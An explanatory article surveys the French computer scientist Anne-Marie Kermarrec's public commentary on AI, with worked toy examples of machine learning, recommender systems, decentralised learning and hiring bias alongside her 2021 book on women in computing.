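# Anne-Marie Kermarrec's public commentary in French on artificial intelligence

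## Who Anne-Marie Kermarrec is and where she writes and speaks

Anne-Marie Kermarrec (born 1970) is a French computer scientist and a professor at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where she heads the Scalable Computing Systems Laboratory. She researches distributed systems, in which many computers work together on one job. She also writes and speaks in French for people outside the field, on women in computing and on artificial intelligence (AI).

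### Career

Kermarrec took her doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 in 1996, with a thesis on copying data in large systems so that it stays available when a part fails. She worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from 2000 to 2004 and then at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where she was a research director until 2015. In April of that year she founded Mediego, a company that sold personalisation to online publishers, and she ran it until its sale in 2019. According to EPFL's *Anne-Marie Kermarrec*, she became a professor at EPFL in January 2020.

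In 2024, the ELLIS Society, a European network of machine-learning researchers, elected her a Fellow, and the French Academy of Sciences elected her a member. The ELLIS fellowship is the better evidence of her standing in AI because it comes from people who work on machine learning. Most of her other awards come from the systems community, including three in 2025: a lifetime achievement award from EuroSys (the European association for computer systems research), a "test of time" award from a conference on dependable systems, and a best paper award from a symposium on reliable and distributed systems. So her peers know her mainly for making large systems work, and her recognition in AI is recent.

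According to EPFL's *Kermarrec, Anne-Marie*, she was also the university's associate vice-president for doctoral and lifelong education until January 2025. That post had some bearing on what the public should learn about computing.

### Machine learning in brief

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The program contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure runs the program on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The update is *w* ← *w* − *η* · d*L*/d*w*, where *w* is a parameter, *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size that the engineer chooses.

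A program computes *w* × *x*, where *w* is its only parameter, and has one example in which *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low. With the squared error *L* = (2*w* − 6)², the derivative is −16, and a step size of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. A second step moves *w* to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. With enough steps, the program ends up multiplying by three, though nobody wrote that instruction.

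Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, uses the same kind of procedure with billions of parameters. For a system that writes text, each example is a stretch of writing and the right answer is the next word. Generative AI also depends on the examples it is given. If a company trains a recruitment program on its past hires, and nearly all of them were men, the program may well rank women lower even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. This is one way to get algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a program treats groups of people, caused by its data or design choices.

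Kermarrec's own work in machine learning covers recommender systems, which choose what a reader sees next, and distributed training, in which a network of machines trains a model.

### Recommender systems and Mediego

A recommender system chooses what to show each user from the past behaviour of that user and of similar ones. Mediego sold this kind of service to the press. A common textbook method fits on a very small news site, with three readers and four articles, where 1 means that the reader opened the article:

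| Reader | Match report | Budget vote | Recipe | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inès | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paul | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Léa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The site has to recommend either the recipe or the film review to Inès, who has read neither. The program first measures how similar she is to each of the other readers. A common measure, cosine similarity, is the number of articles two readers share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Inès and Paul share two articles and have read two and three, so their similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Inès and Léa share one article and have read two each, so theirs is 1/√4, or 0.5. The program then scores each article Inès hasn't read by adding up the similarities between her and the readers who opened it. The film review scores 0.82 and the recipe 0.5, so the site recommends the film review.

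The program never used what the articles were about. It also treated every 0 the same, although Inès may have disliked the look of the recipe or may never have seen it. A new reader with no history has a similarity of zero to everyone, so the method can't recommend anything to her (engineers call this the cold-start problem).

Suppose Inès then opens the film review because it was on her screen. Her row is now identical to Paul's, so their similarity rises to 1, while her similarity to Léa drops to 1/√6, about 0.41. The recipe's score therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.41, though Inès has done nothing to reject the recipe. The system has counted a click on its own suggestion as evidence of her taste. On a real site, with thousands of articles and many such steps, this loop can narrow what a reader comes across, and engineers who want to counter it have to add variety on purpose.

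How strong the effect is in practice depends on the site and on what its owner asks the program to maximise, so a toy example can't show it. Kermarrec sold such a system to publishers for about four years, and so had to deal with the question of what to maximise.

### Decentralised learning

Most training of large models takes place in data centres under the control of one company. Decentralised learning is an alternative in which many machines train a shared model while each keeps its own data. They exchange only model updates, and there is no central server. (In the better-known federated learning, the data also stay where they are, but a server usually collects and combines the updates.)

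We can follow a round using the one-parameter program from before. Four machines, A to D, are arranged in a ring, so each has two neighbours. All start with *w* = 1. Each holds one private example with *x* = 2, but the right answer differs from machine to machine.

1. Every machine takes one training step on its own example, exactly as above.
2. Every machine sends its new *w* to its two neighbours.
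3. Every machine replaces its *w* with the average of three values, its own and the two that arrived.
4. The next round starts from there.

| Machine | Private right answer | *w* after its own step | *w* after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.8 | 1.40 |
| B | 4 | 1.4 | 1.93 |
| C | 10 | 2.6 | 1.67 |
| D | 2 | 1.0 | 1.80 |

Averaging narrows the range of the four values from between 1.0 and 2.6 to between 1.40 and 1.93. Their mean stays at 1.7, so the exchange brings the copies closer together without losing what the machines have jointly learned. In the next round the mean rises to 2.12, and it keeps climbing towards 2.75, the value that fits all four examples best. No machine could have found that value alone. A would have settled at 3 and D at 1. The copies never become identical, because each machine's own example keeps pulling its copy towards a different value. The differences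 are larger when the data vary more between machines.

In the toy model, a shared update can reveal private data, even though privacy is the usual selling point of this approach. Suppose B knows that A started at 1, with a step size of 0.05 and *x* = 2. When A sends its new value of 1.8, B can work out that A's private answer was 6. The calculation is far harder for real updates, which mix many examples and very many parameters, but researchers have recovered training data from those too. Keeping data at home therefore protects it less than it might appear to, unless the designers add further protection.

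The machines also have to send each other a lot of data. A model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, so a machine with two neighbours sends four gigabytes in every round. Some machines are slow and some drop out halfway. These are old problems in distributed systems, and Kermarrec had worked on them long before the current interest in AI. EPFL lists epidemic algorithms and peer-to-peer networks among her research interests, along with system support for machine learning. In an epidemic algorithm, each machine passes what it has to a few others, often picked at random, much as a rumour spreads. If the number of machines that have the message doubles at each step, it reaches about a thousand machines in ten steps and about a million in twenty. In practice it takes somewhat longer, since some machines are sent a message they already have. Decentralised learning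 is similar to this, but the machines pass on model parameters and average them.

She teaches in the same area at EPFL. In one course, students read and present recent research on machine-learning systems. Another covers systems for managing and analysing large amounts of data.

### What this background qualifies her to judge

Kermarrec speaks as a specialist on some questions about AI. She can explain what training a model requires in machines, data and communication, and whether it has to happen inside a few large companies. She can also explain how a recommender system makes its choices and what publishers want from one. Her remarks on these subjects carry weight even when they are short and lack references.

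Her training gives her much less of an advantage on whether a language model understands what it writes, how many jobs AI will replace, or what the law should require. She will know the technology better than most people who comment on these questions, but the difficult part of each lies in philosophy, economics or law. Algorithmic bias falls somewhere between. She is well equipped to explain how skewed data produce a skewed program, but finding out how much harm a given program does to women, for example, requires measuring its effects in the world. Her long experience as a woman in a field with few women is also evidence on that question, though of a different kind from a measurement.

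Running Mediego gave her practical knowledge that few academics have, but until 2019 it also gave her a commercial interest in people thinking well of personalisation. Anything she said on that subject while she ran the company deserves a little more caution than what she has said since.

### Where she writes and speaks

Kermarrec's longest French text for general readers is *Numérique, compter avec les femmes* (2021), a 240-page book from the Paris publisher Odile Jacob. The title plays on *compter avec*, which means both "to count with" and "to reckon with". A book is the best kind of source for an author's settled views, because she chooses the subjects and has room to argue. A talk or press interview is weaker evidence, and a radio remark is weaker still, because the presenter picks the question and the answer may have to fit into half a minute.

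Binaire, a French blog that explains computing, is where one would most expect a computer scientist to write for the public. The newspaper *Le Monde* hosted it in 2014 and still did in 2021, and the blog's old and recent posts now appear on a separate site. Serge Abiteboul, a computer science researcher at Inria, founded Binaire and is one of its editors, according to his *CV*. The Société informatique de France (2024), the French learned society for computing, counts the blog among its activities. When Binaire was new, the society (2014) wrote that the blog was for interested, open-minded readers who need not be computer scientists, while the society's bulletin, *1024*, was for students, teachers, researchers and engineers in the field.

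Much of the blog consists of guest texts and long interviews, and computing is often only the starting point. In the interview *Magie numérique et défis juridiques*, Lazaro (2021), a professor at the Centre for Philosophy of Law in Louvain, moves the discussion towards law, philosophy and anthropology. The blog also has lighter pieces on AI, such as *Isaac, la pomme et l'IA*, a short tale by Natkin, an emeritus professor. In it, a young Isaac N. asks an AI to analyse every video of a falling apple on the internet. He gets an almost perfectly reliable prediction that apples fall, sees no need to ask why, and so never discovers gravitation. Natkin wrote the tale after hearing the head of the French weather service on the radio discuss replacing mathematical forecasting models with AI.

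The tone is collegial. The interviewers address Lazaro with the familiar *tu*, and two of the editors introduce Natkin as "notre collègue". This gives a guest time to explain a difficult point correctly, but it is a poor test of how a view holds up under hostile questions. Kermarrec moves in the same circle. In January 2014 she sat with Abiteboul on the 17-member scientific council of the Société informatique de France (2014). In a text on Binaire, she would therefore be writing among friends, though for outside readers.

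Her dated French items for a general audience include these:

- 17 February 2021: *Numérique, compter avec les femmes*, her book on women in computing, which takes in bias in AI.
- 8 March 2021: an interview with Inria about diversity in computing.
- 28 May 2021: an online talk with the same title as the book, in the seminar series of the Institut Émilie du Châtelet's *Sexe et genre* (2021); her abstract does not mention AI.

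Of the three, only the book clearly deals with AI. All three predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022 and brought generative AI into wide public use. Her 2021 writing on AI concerned an earlier generation of systems, and it would be a mistake to read it as a judgment of current ones.

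## Her 2021 book on women in computing and what it says about AI

Kermarrec wrote *Numérique, compter avec les femmes* about the shortage of women in computing, drawing on her own years in research and business. She outlined her case in the abstract for a talk of the same title at the Institut Émilie du Châtelet, where she called computing "particulièrement sinistré" (roughly, a disaster area) for gender parity. She wrote that too few girls choose it after school, few of the women who make a career in it break through the glass ceiling, and the field still suffers from stereotypes deeply rooted in society. She also said she would present some of the pioneers and suggest ways to speed up change.

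Official Swiss figures from the same year support Kermarrec's point. According to Collet (2021), in *L'intelligence artificielle a été conçue par des hommes pour des hommes*, women held 18.2% of computing jobs in Switzerland and made up about 12% of computing students at the federal institutes of technology, which include EPFL. Isabelle Collet trained as a computer scientist and now studies gender and education at the University of Geneva. She is a useful comparison because she has written far more than Kermarrec on why programs treat women differently.

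AI is one of many subjects in Kermarrec's book. Her own list of its contents runs from the small number of women Nobel laureates to bias in AI and sex robots. *Does computer science still have a 'woman problem'?*, by the EPFL journalist Tanya Petersen, adds sexual harassment in Silicon Valley. Both lists name subjects without giving conclusions, so they show that in 2021 Kermarrec saw bias in AI as part of the problem of women in computing, but not how she explained it or which cases she used.

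The sex robots suggest that she had more in mind than unfair decisions. A sex robot doesn't select or reject anybody, so the question it raises is how its makers portray women. Collet raised a similar question about voice assistants in an interview with the journalist Marion Police (2021), in *Il faudrait dire aux filles*. Collet said that most assistants have the voice of a polite young woman who is always available, although in real life men do this kind of work too.

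The book's early attention came from sympathetic institutions. Inria, Kermarrec's former employer, published an interview with her on International Women's Day under a headline about her strong commitment to diversity. EPFL, her current employer, brought her together online with two other women professors, and a gender-studies institute invited her to speak. Like Binaire's interviews among colleagues, this attention is not evidence that the book persuaded doubters.

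### How past decisions produce a biased program

An invented example illustrates algorithmic bias in recruitment. A company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, all equally qualified. Its managers hired 320 of the men (40%) and 40 of the women (20%). Engineers train a program to predict from an application whether the managers would have hired the person. Since everyone is equally qualified, sex is the only field that helps with the prediction, and the program gives every man a score of 0.4 and every woman 0.2.

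Fifty men and fifty women then apply, again equally qualified. If the program recommends people at the rates in the records, it picks 20 men and 10 women. It does well on the engineers' test because it matches the managers' behaviour as closely as the records allow.

The company could easily hire fewer women with the program than its managers did, even though the program copies them accurately. The managers hired women at half the rate of men. The program scores every man above every woman, so if the company has 30 posts and takes the 30 highest scores, it hires only men.

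The obvious repair is to delete the sex field, but other fields may reveal the same thing. Say that half of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's sports team on their CV. The managers hired 20 of those 100 past applicants. They hired 340 of the other 900, or about 38%. So the program scores anyone who mentions such a team at 0.2 and everyone else at 0.38, and women still do worse:

| What the program has to go on | Men recommended, of 50 | Women recommended, of 50 |
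|---|---|---|
| The sex field | 20 | 10 |
| No sex field, but the sports team | about 19 | about 14 |
| Nothing connected with sex | 18 | 18 |

With a single clue, nearly half of the original gap remains. Real CVs contain many clues (Collet mentions sports and maternity leave), and if together they identify almost every woman, the result returns to the one in the top row.

Collet's preferred fix is to "redresser" the data, which means testing the program's output and adjusting its input until the results fit the values the company wants to uphold. Here the engineers could relabel 40 of the 160 rejected women as hires. That would bring the women's hiring rate to 80 out of 200, the same 40% as the men's, and the program would recommend 20 people from each group. Relabeling is easy here only because the applicants are identical. With real applicants, somebody has to decide which rejections were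 unjust and what counts as fair. Collet told Kylian Marcos (2021), in *Pour la Journée des droits des femmes, le sexisme des algorithmes expliqué*, that one conference on ethics in AI had produced 21 definitions of fairness. She found this philosophically fascinating but awkward for anyone who has to write the program.

### Amazon's recruitment software and Collet's "scapegoat"

Collet's main real example closely resembles the invented one. She writes that in 2014 Amazon set out to build software that would pick the five best CVs from a pile. The company trained it on the CVs it had received over ten years. Men had done better at Amazon, and the software favoured their CVs and marked women's down. Amazon gave up the experiment after three years. Collet told Marion Police that setting the software to ignore sex did not help, because a CV contains other clues to it.

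Her two accounts of Amazon's software differ. In the March interview, she said that Amazon directly hired the five people the software picked, for a trial period. In her August article, she wrote that the tendency to reject women came up during tests in an experiment that Amazon then stopped. If the interview is right, women missed out on jobs because of the software, but if the article is right, perhaps none did. The article is probably more reliable, since she had time to check it. Both accounts depend on what sources told the press, and neither includes a figure for how much the software marked women down. The case is therefore decent evidence that this kind of bias can arise in a large company with skilled engineers, but weak evidence of how large the bias is.

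Collet told Marcos that Amazon blamed the AI, but that the sexism lay in its human resources policy and "l'IA a servi de bouc émissaire" (AI served as a scapegoat). In her view, Amazon needed to throw out the personnel system. She had raised the same question a year earlier in the title of a blog post, *Les algorithmes sont-ils sexistes ?* (Are algorithms sexist?), which continues in brackets "unless it's society" (Collet, 2020).

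The invented example partly supports her scapegoat argument, because the program does exactly what the engineers asked and the records were already unfair before anyone wrote code. But the example also shows two weaknesses in the argument.

Software can add to the unfairness it inherits. Taking the top 30 scores turned a rate of one half into zero, though no manager had ever decided to hire only men. Collet acknowledges this elsewhere, having told Marcos that algorithms give a more stereotyped version of reality. The scapegoat argument also understates the engineers' responsibility. Numeum's reading note *Les oubliées du numérique* (2020) highlights a line from Collet's 2019 book, that an algorithm does strictly what it is asked to do. If so, whoever sets the task shares the blame, and in the example the engineers chose past hiring decisions as the thing to predict.

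Another problem with treating the software's output as proof of Amazon's sexism is that a program can mark women down even if nobody has discriminated. Suppose the invented managers had been fair and had hired 40% of each group, or 320 men and 80 women. A program that compared successful with unsuccessful applicants would find no difference between the sexes, but one that only measured resemblance to past hires could favour men, because they made up four out of five hires. Collet may well be right about Amazon, since she also says that men there had better careers and better pay, but that evidence is separate from the software's output.

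### Whether more women among the builders would make AI fairer

Suppose an all-male team built the invented program, and a mixed team now takes over. If the program is trained on the same 1,000 records with the same target, it will give the same 20 men and 10 women. The new team can make a difference only by doing something differently. Someone may compare the two rates, which takes a minute, and then ask why the program is predicting the managers' decisions at all.

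The team might have the program predict how well people do in the job. If 240 of the 320 men and 30 of the 40 women did well in their first year, that is 75% of each, and the data would no longer lead the program to favor men. This works only if the new measure is fair. At a company where men win promotion more easily, a program that predicts promotion brings the old bias back. The company also does not know how the 640 people it turned away would have performed.

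The argument for mixed teams is that a woman is more likely than a man to think of making this check, and most of the evidence for it consists of oversights. Collet writes that early health apps counted steps and heartbeats but did not track menstrual cycles, which concerned about half of the population but only about 10% of developers. In 2020 she and two journalism students asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, where to buy condoms and where to buy sanitary products, and it could answer only the first question. In *Mixité et intelligence artificielle* (2019), an article for the French human-rights league (LDH), Aude Bernheim and Flora Vincent make the same argument about face recognition. If the team had included someone like Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist known for testing such programs, somebody might have suggested trying a dark-skinned woman's face.

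Their "might" is justified, because each of these examples explains a known failure by the make-up of the team, and none compares similar products from different teams. The explanation also fits missing features, which people who would use them are well placed to notice, better than it fits bias from data. Collet's example is an image search on Google, where "écoliers" (schoolboys, or schoolchildren in general) brought up children on their way to school and "écolières" (schoolgirls) brought up sexualised young women in costume. In her account, most people who typed the feminine word went on to open erotic pictures, and the search engine counted those clicks as a sign of relevance. This is the same loop as in a recommender system. Hiring more women at Google would not change what people click on, though it might lead someone there to override the clicks sooner.

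In Trousse à projets' *Le numérique c’est pour les garçons !*, Anne Siegel, a computer scientist at the French national research centre CNRS, similarly distinguishes bias that mostly male programmers write into a system from bias that comes from its data. When Marion Police asked Collet whether lack of diversity in the profession explains such bias, her answer was more careful than the headline of her article: "en partie, mais pas uniquement" (partly, but not only). She said the lack of diversity mainly affected the range of products that companies develop. She added that poor results on dark skin are older than AI, since manufacturers had tuned photographic film to white faces.

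Kermarrec also asks for teams to be at least 30% women, because one woman among ten men may feel she has no right to oppose the majority. The reasoning is plausible, but she cited no study for the threshold. Even a large minority needs some power to act on what it notices. Collet said Google's treatment of its AI ethics unit had made her less optimistic. The unit's co-head, Margaret Mitchell, was locked out of her account while looking into a colleague's removal. Collet also observed that companies respond to bad publicity, as Apple did when it changed Siri after public criticism. So outsiders can sometimes get problems fixed that a mixed team might have caught, but only after the product has reached the public.

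Kermarrec argues that if women had been present at the start of AI research, researchers would probably have treated language as the mark of intelligence and given less attention to chess. Nobody can test this, but mostly male teams were already working on machine translation in the 1950s, which is some evidence against it.

More recent French-language commentary has emphasised data and society. In a lecture in December 2025, the law professor Céline Castets-Renard traced AI's gender bias to society and to unrepresentative databases, according to Université Paris Dauphine - PSL's *Compte rendu de la conférence Femmes et droit de l’IA* (2026). Gaëlle Falcon, a management professor interviewed in Université Laval's *Trois questions sur les biais de genre liés à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), says that women often face discrimination when organisations use AI to decide on jobs and credit.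 Both give expert opinion, not measurements of current systems. A language model that reads CVs today has learned from a vast range of text, whereas Amazon's software learned from one company's files, so the model's bias could differ in size and even in direction.

### Remedies and the responsibility of computer scientists

Kermarrec said that the book sketches some solutions where she has any, because there is no magic solution here either. The one remedy Petersen attributes to her is tackling the structural problems in education that keep girls out of computing long before university. In the same EPFL discussion, her colleague Carmela Troncoso put more emphasis on making discrimination visible and on what men should do.

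Changing schools is a slow way to make AI fairer. A reform that reached twelve-year-olds in 2021 would produce its first working engineers in the early 2030s, and by the argument above they would improve AI mainly by noticing more. The reform would still be worth having for the girls' sake, but the repair of existing data and programs can't wait for it. Collet is pessimistic about the pace of that work too. She told Marcos that there is so much biased data that five or ten years will not change things.

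Collet and Bertrand (2024), writing in the bulletin of the Société informatique de France, argue that the only effective measures for bringing women into computing are those that act on the system, and that schemes aimed at women can imply that women are the problem. Kermarrec similarly stresses structural barriers in education.

Collet is much more specific about the duties of people who build and use AI. She wants them to correct the data and to keep decision-support tools from making the decisions themselves. Her example is Facebook, which stopped lesbian groups from using the word "lesbian" in their names because it was statistically associated with pornography. She says the statistics were correct, but a person should still have made the decision. She also thinks AI could help correct human bias. For example, a company could ask for a shortlist of three men and three women, and the software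 would deliver one.

Kermarrec says nothing comparable in her public descriptions of the book. She attributes the stereotypes to society, places the first remedy in schools, and doesn't mention any particular duty for the engineers who train a model.

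## Her blog posts, op-eds, interviews and talks on AI

About a year before her book came out, Kermarrec's abstract for an online talk on recommender systems in the press described the engineers' side of machine learning. Searches, including of *Le Temps* and the Swiss broadcaster RTS, found no French blog post, op-ed or interview of hers devoted to AI, and nothing on generative AI since 2022. She may well have said more, because the searches covered only a small part of Binaire and left out *Ouest-France*, France Culture and recorded talks.

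Kermarrec's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists no op-eds, blog posts or interviews, but it also omits her 2021 book, so their absence is weak evidence that there are none. It lists three roles in which AI probably comes up: the scientific committee of EPFL's Media Center (since 2020), the scientific leadership of its Center for Sustainable Computing (since 2022) and the French Presidential Scientific Council (since 2024). These roles indicate which subjects she deals with, but not her views on them.

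### The 2020 talk on recommender systems

She gave the talk on 11 March 2020 in a Franco-African online seminar on computing. Its title, *Voyage au centre d'un système de recommandation média*, plays on Jules Verne's *Voyage au centre de la Terre*. The abstract is unsigned, but speakers normally write their own, so she probably wrote it. Her audience was mainly other researchers and students, so she could assume they knew what machine learning was.

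In *Voyage au centre d'un système de recommandation média*, Kermarrec (2020) writes that recommender systems, made famous by Amazon and Netflix, rely on machine learning, and that research on personalisation has focused mainly on improving the algorithms. But building a recommender system "va bien au-delà" (goes well beyond that), she argues, especially in online media, where data is plentiful and changes very quickly. She planned to discuss the difficulty of delivering relevant recommendations to many users in real time.

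This is the closest she comes to calling something in AI overrated, though she criticises only where researchers put their effort and doesn't dispute what the programs can do.

### Why speed matters more for news than for films

The amount of data is already a problem for the textbook method. The toy news site with Inès, Paul and Léa had three pairs of readers to compare. With *n* readers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a site with a million readers has about 500 billion. A machine that compares a million pairs a second would need nearly six days, by which time the articles would be out of date. A hundred machines could finish in under an hour and a half, but someone would have to divide up the data, move it around and deal with machines that fail.

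Engineers can also avoid most of the comparisons. The program keeps a list of, say, ten similar readers for each reader, and looks for better matches only among the people on those ten readers' lists. That gives at most 100 candidates per reader, or 100 million comparisons for the whole site, which one machine can do in under two minutes. The program needs several passes to find good matches and will miss some, so the results are slightly less accurate, but they are ready the same morning.

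The speed of change is a separate problem, and an invented example shows why it could matter more than the quality of the algorithm. A news article loses half of its remaining audience every six hours, and a film loses half of its remaining audience every year. Each starts with 10,000 potential viewers. A refined program gets 10% of them to click on its suggestion, but it needs so much computing that it runs only once a day. A crude program gets only 5%, but it runs every hour. Neither can suggest an item until its next run. In the worst case, the item comes out just after a run:

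| Program | Article: audience left | Article: clicks | Film: audience left | Film: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined, runs daily | 625 | about 63 | 9,981 | 998 |
| Crude, runs hourly | 8,909 | 445 | 9,999 | 500 |

The refined program gets twice as many clicks for the film but only about a seventh as many for the article. Even if the article comes out halfway between two daily runs, the refined program gets 250 clicks. A researcher comparing the two programs on an archive of old clicks would see only the 10% and the 5%, and would choose the wrong program for a newspaper.

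The result depends on how quickly readers lose interest. A recipe or a long investigation may keep its audience for months, in which case the better algorithm wins, as it does for the film. Kermarrec allows for this by saying that her point matters most for online media.

The history of Netflix, one of her two examples, fits her argument. In 2009 it paid a million dollars to a team that had improved the accuracy of its rating predictions by 10%. Netflix used two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but never the full winning entry, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. The case isn't a clean test, since Netflix was also moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, which changed what it needed to predict.

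### How the 2020 argument looks in late 2026

Kermarrec's abstract contains no forecast of what AI would be able to do, but her point about engineering has held up, and it applies to generative AI too. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. In the simplest design, the machine reads all of the parameters from memory for every word (or piece of a word) it writes. If its chips can read 3,500 gigabytes a second, it writes 25 words a second for one user. Engineers can have it work on 50 users' texts during the same read, which raises the total to as much as 1,250 words a second. This doesn't make the model more capable, but it can reduce the cost of each answer to as little as a fiftieth.

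Her account of the purpose of recommender systems is more dated. Kermarrec writes that they help users select the information that interests them. A news site can now also have a language model write a summary for each reader. The main worry is then whether the summary is accurate, which hardly comes up when a program only picks from articles by journalists.

The description was generous even in 2020. A publisher also wants clicks, time on the site and subscriptions, and a program that maximises those won't always show people what they would have chosen themselves. Kermarrec asks for "relevant" recommendations without defining the word. If relevant means likely to get a click, the program can learn from clicks on its own suggestions. She no longer ran Mediego by then, but she describes the product much as its seller would. Still, the abstract is only a paragraph long and she was writing about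 engineering, so it would be unfair to say she dismissed the problem.

### Similar complaints from other specialists

Other specialists were making related complaints on Binaire two years later. The blog's posts for February 2022 include pieces on virtual worlds and AI in medicine, as well as *Alexandra Elbakyan* (2022), an interview with the founder of Sci-Hub, a free library of research papers.

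Wendy Mackay, who studies how people interact with computers, had just taken up the computing chair at the Collège de France. In her text for Binaire, she wrote that much AI research concentrates on making algorithms more powerful and pays less attention to how they affect the people who use them. Kermarrec also objects to the focus on algorithms, but she goes on to discuss machines and data, while Mackay discusses users. Mackay wants people to stay in charge of the interaction, which she calls "l'ordinateur dans la boucle" (the computer in the loop), reversing the usual "human in the loop". She also points to critical systems in which small flaws in the user interface led to catastrophes that a better algorithm would not have prevented.

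The orthodontist Masrour Makaremi, who was finishing a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, told Binaire that AI tools for doctors ignore how experts think. He gave the example of a chess player who sees a good move on a board within seconds, but who would probably answer more slowly, and perhaps less well, if given the same position as a list of codes. A medical program can likewise be correct but present its result in a form that the doctor can't use well. Makaremi had therefore set up a small AI research team inside his clinic, where it could talk to the doctors, nurses and assistants every day.

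He was also more direct about hype than Kermarrec, warning that AI could enter another "winter", when users abandon it after unfulfilled promises. ChatGPT appeared nine months later and no such winter has followed, but his advice about designing tools with doctors doesn't depend on that forecast.

Kermarrec, Mackay and Makaremi each conclude that the neglected part of AI is the one they work on. All three could be right, since specialists are well placed to notice what others overlook. But none of them gives figures for how much research goes into algorithms and how much into everything else. Their agreement therefore supports the claim that a good algorithm isn't enough more strongly than the claim that researchers have neglected any particular part of the rest.

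That month, in a Binaire article on virtual worlds, Pascal Guitton and Nicolas Roussel also cited Solipsis, a French project Kermarrec had worked on, as an example of research into the architectures such worlds need to grow. Kermarrec lists a 2008 innovation award for the software. Solipsis was not an AI project, but it faced the difficulty she described in 2020, that something that works for a few users may need a different design to work for a million.

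### What the public should learn

In her abstract for the May 2021 seminar on women in computing, Kermarrec (2021), in *Numérique*, argued for more women in the profession because computing is present in every part of society and of our lives, even more so since the pandemic began. The same observation could also support a case for digital literacy, meaning enough understanding of computing to use it, question it and take part in decisions about it.

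Kermarrec's emphasis on the years long before university also concerns who goes into computing. Teaching future computer scientists differs from teaching everyone else. Pupils who will never write a program still need some idea of why a news site shows them one article and not another, and her remarks about girls and computing don't settle what those pupils should learn, at what age or from whom.

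Her 2020 argument is useful to such a pupil, although she did not present it as a lesson for schools. People tend to blame "the algorithm" for whatever appears on their screens. If a new article is missing from a reader's suggestions, the program may have rated it a poor match, or it may not have run since the article came out. The reader can't tell which from the screen. A lesson only on how a program measures similarity between readers would leave out the second explanation.

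However, more skill with data doesn't always lead people to sounder conclusions. On Binaire, Crystal Lee described a six-month study she did with a team from MIT on groups opposed to masks during the pandemic. They analysed half a million tweets and more than 41,000 data visualisations, and observed anti-mask groups on Facebook. Many of the groups made their own charts and questioned where official figures came from. Lee found that they argued against public health measures using skills and concepts associated with scientific work, including some that researchers could well teach their students.

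By the usual definition, these people had a good deal of digital literacy, since they used and questioned data and took part in a public decision. But many of them seem to have lacked a sense of which doubts were well founded, which takes knowledge of the subject (here, how diseases spread) as well as of charts. A school course on AI could have the same gap. Pupils who learn only that programs can be biased or wrong may distrust all of them equally, including those that work well.

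Lee's findings give reason for caution about what such courses can achieve, but they don't show that the courses fail. Her team studied people who were already active in online arguments, and many others with the same skills may have looked at the same charts and put on a mask. To test whether the courses work, researchers would have to give one to some pupils and not others, then ask both groups some months later to judge the same misleading chart.
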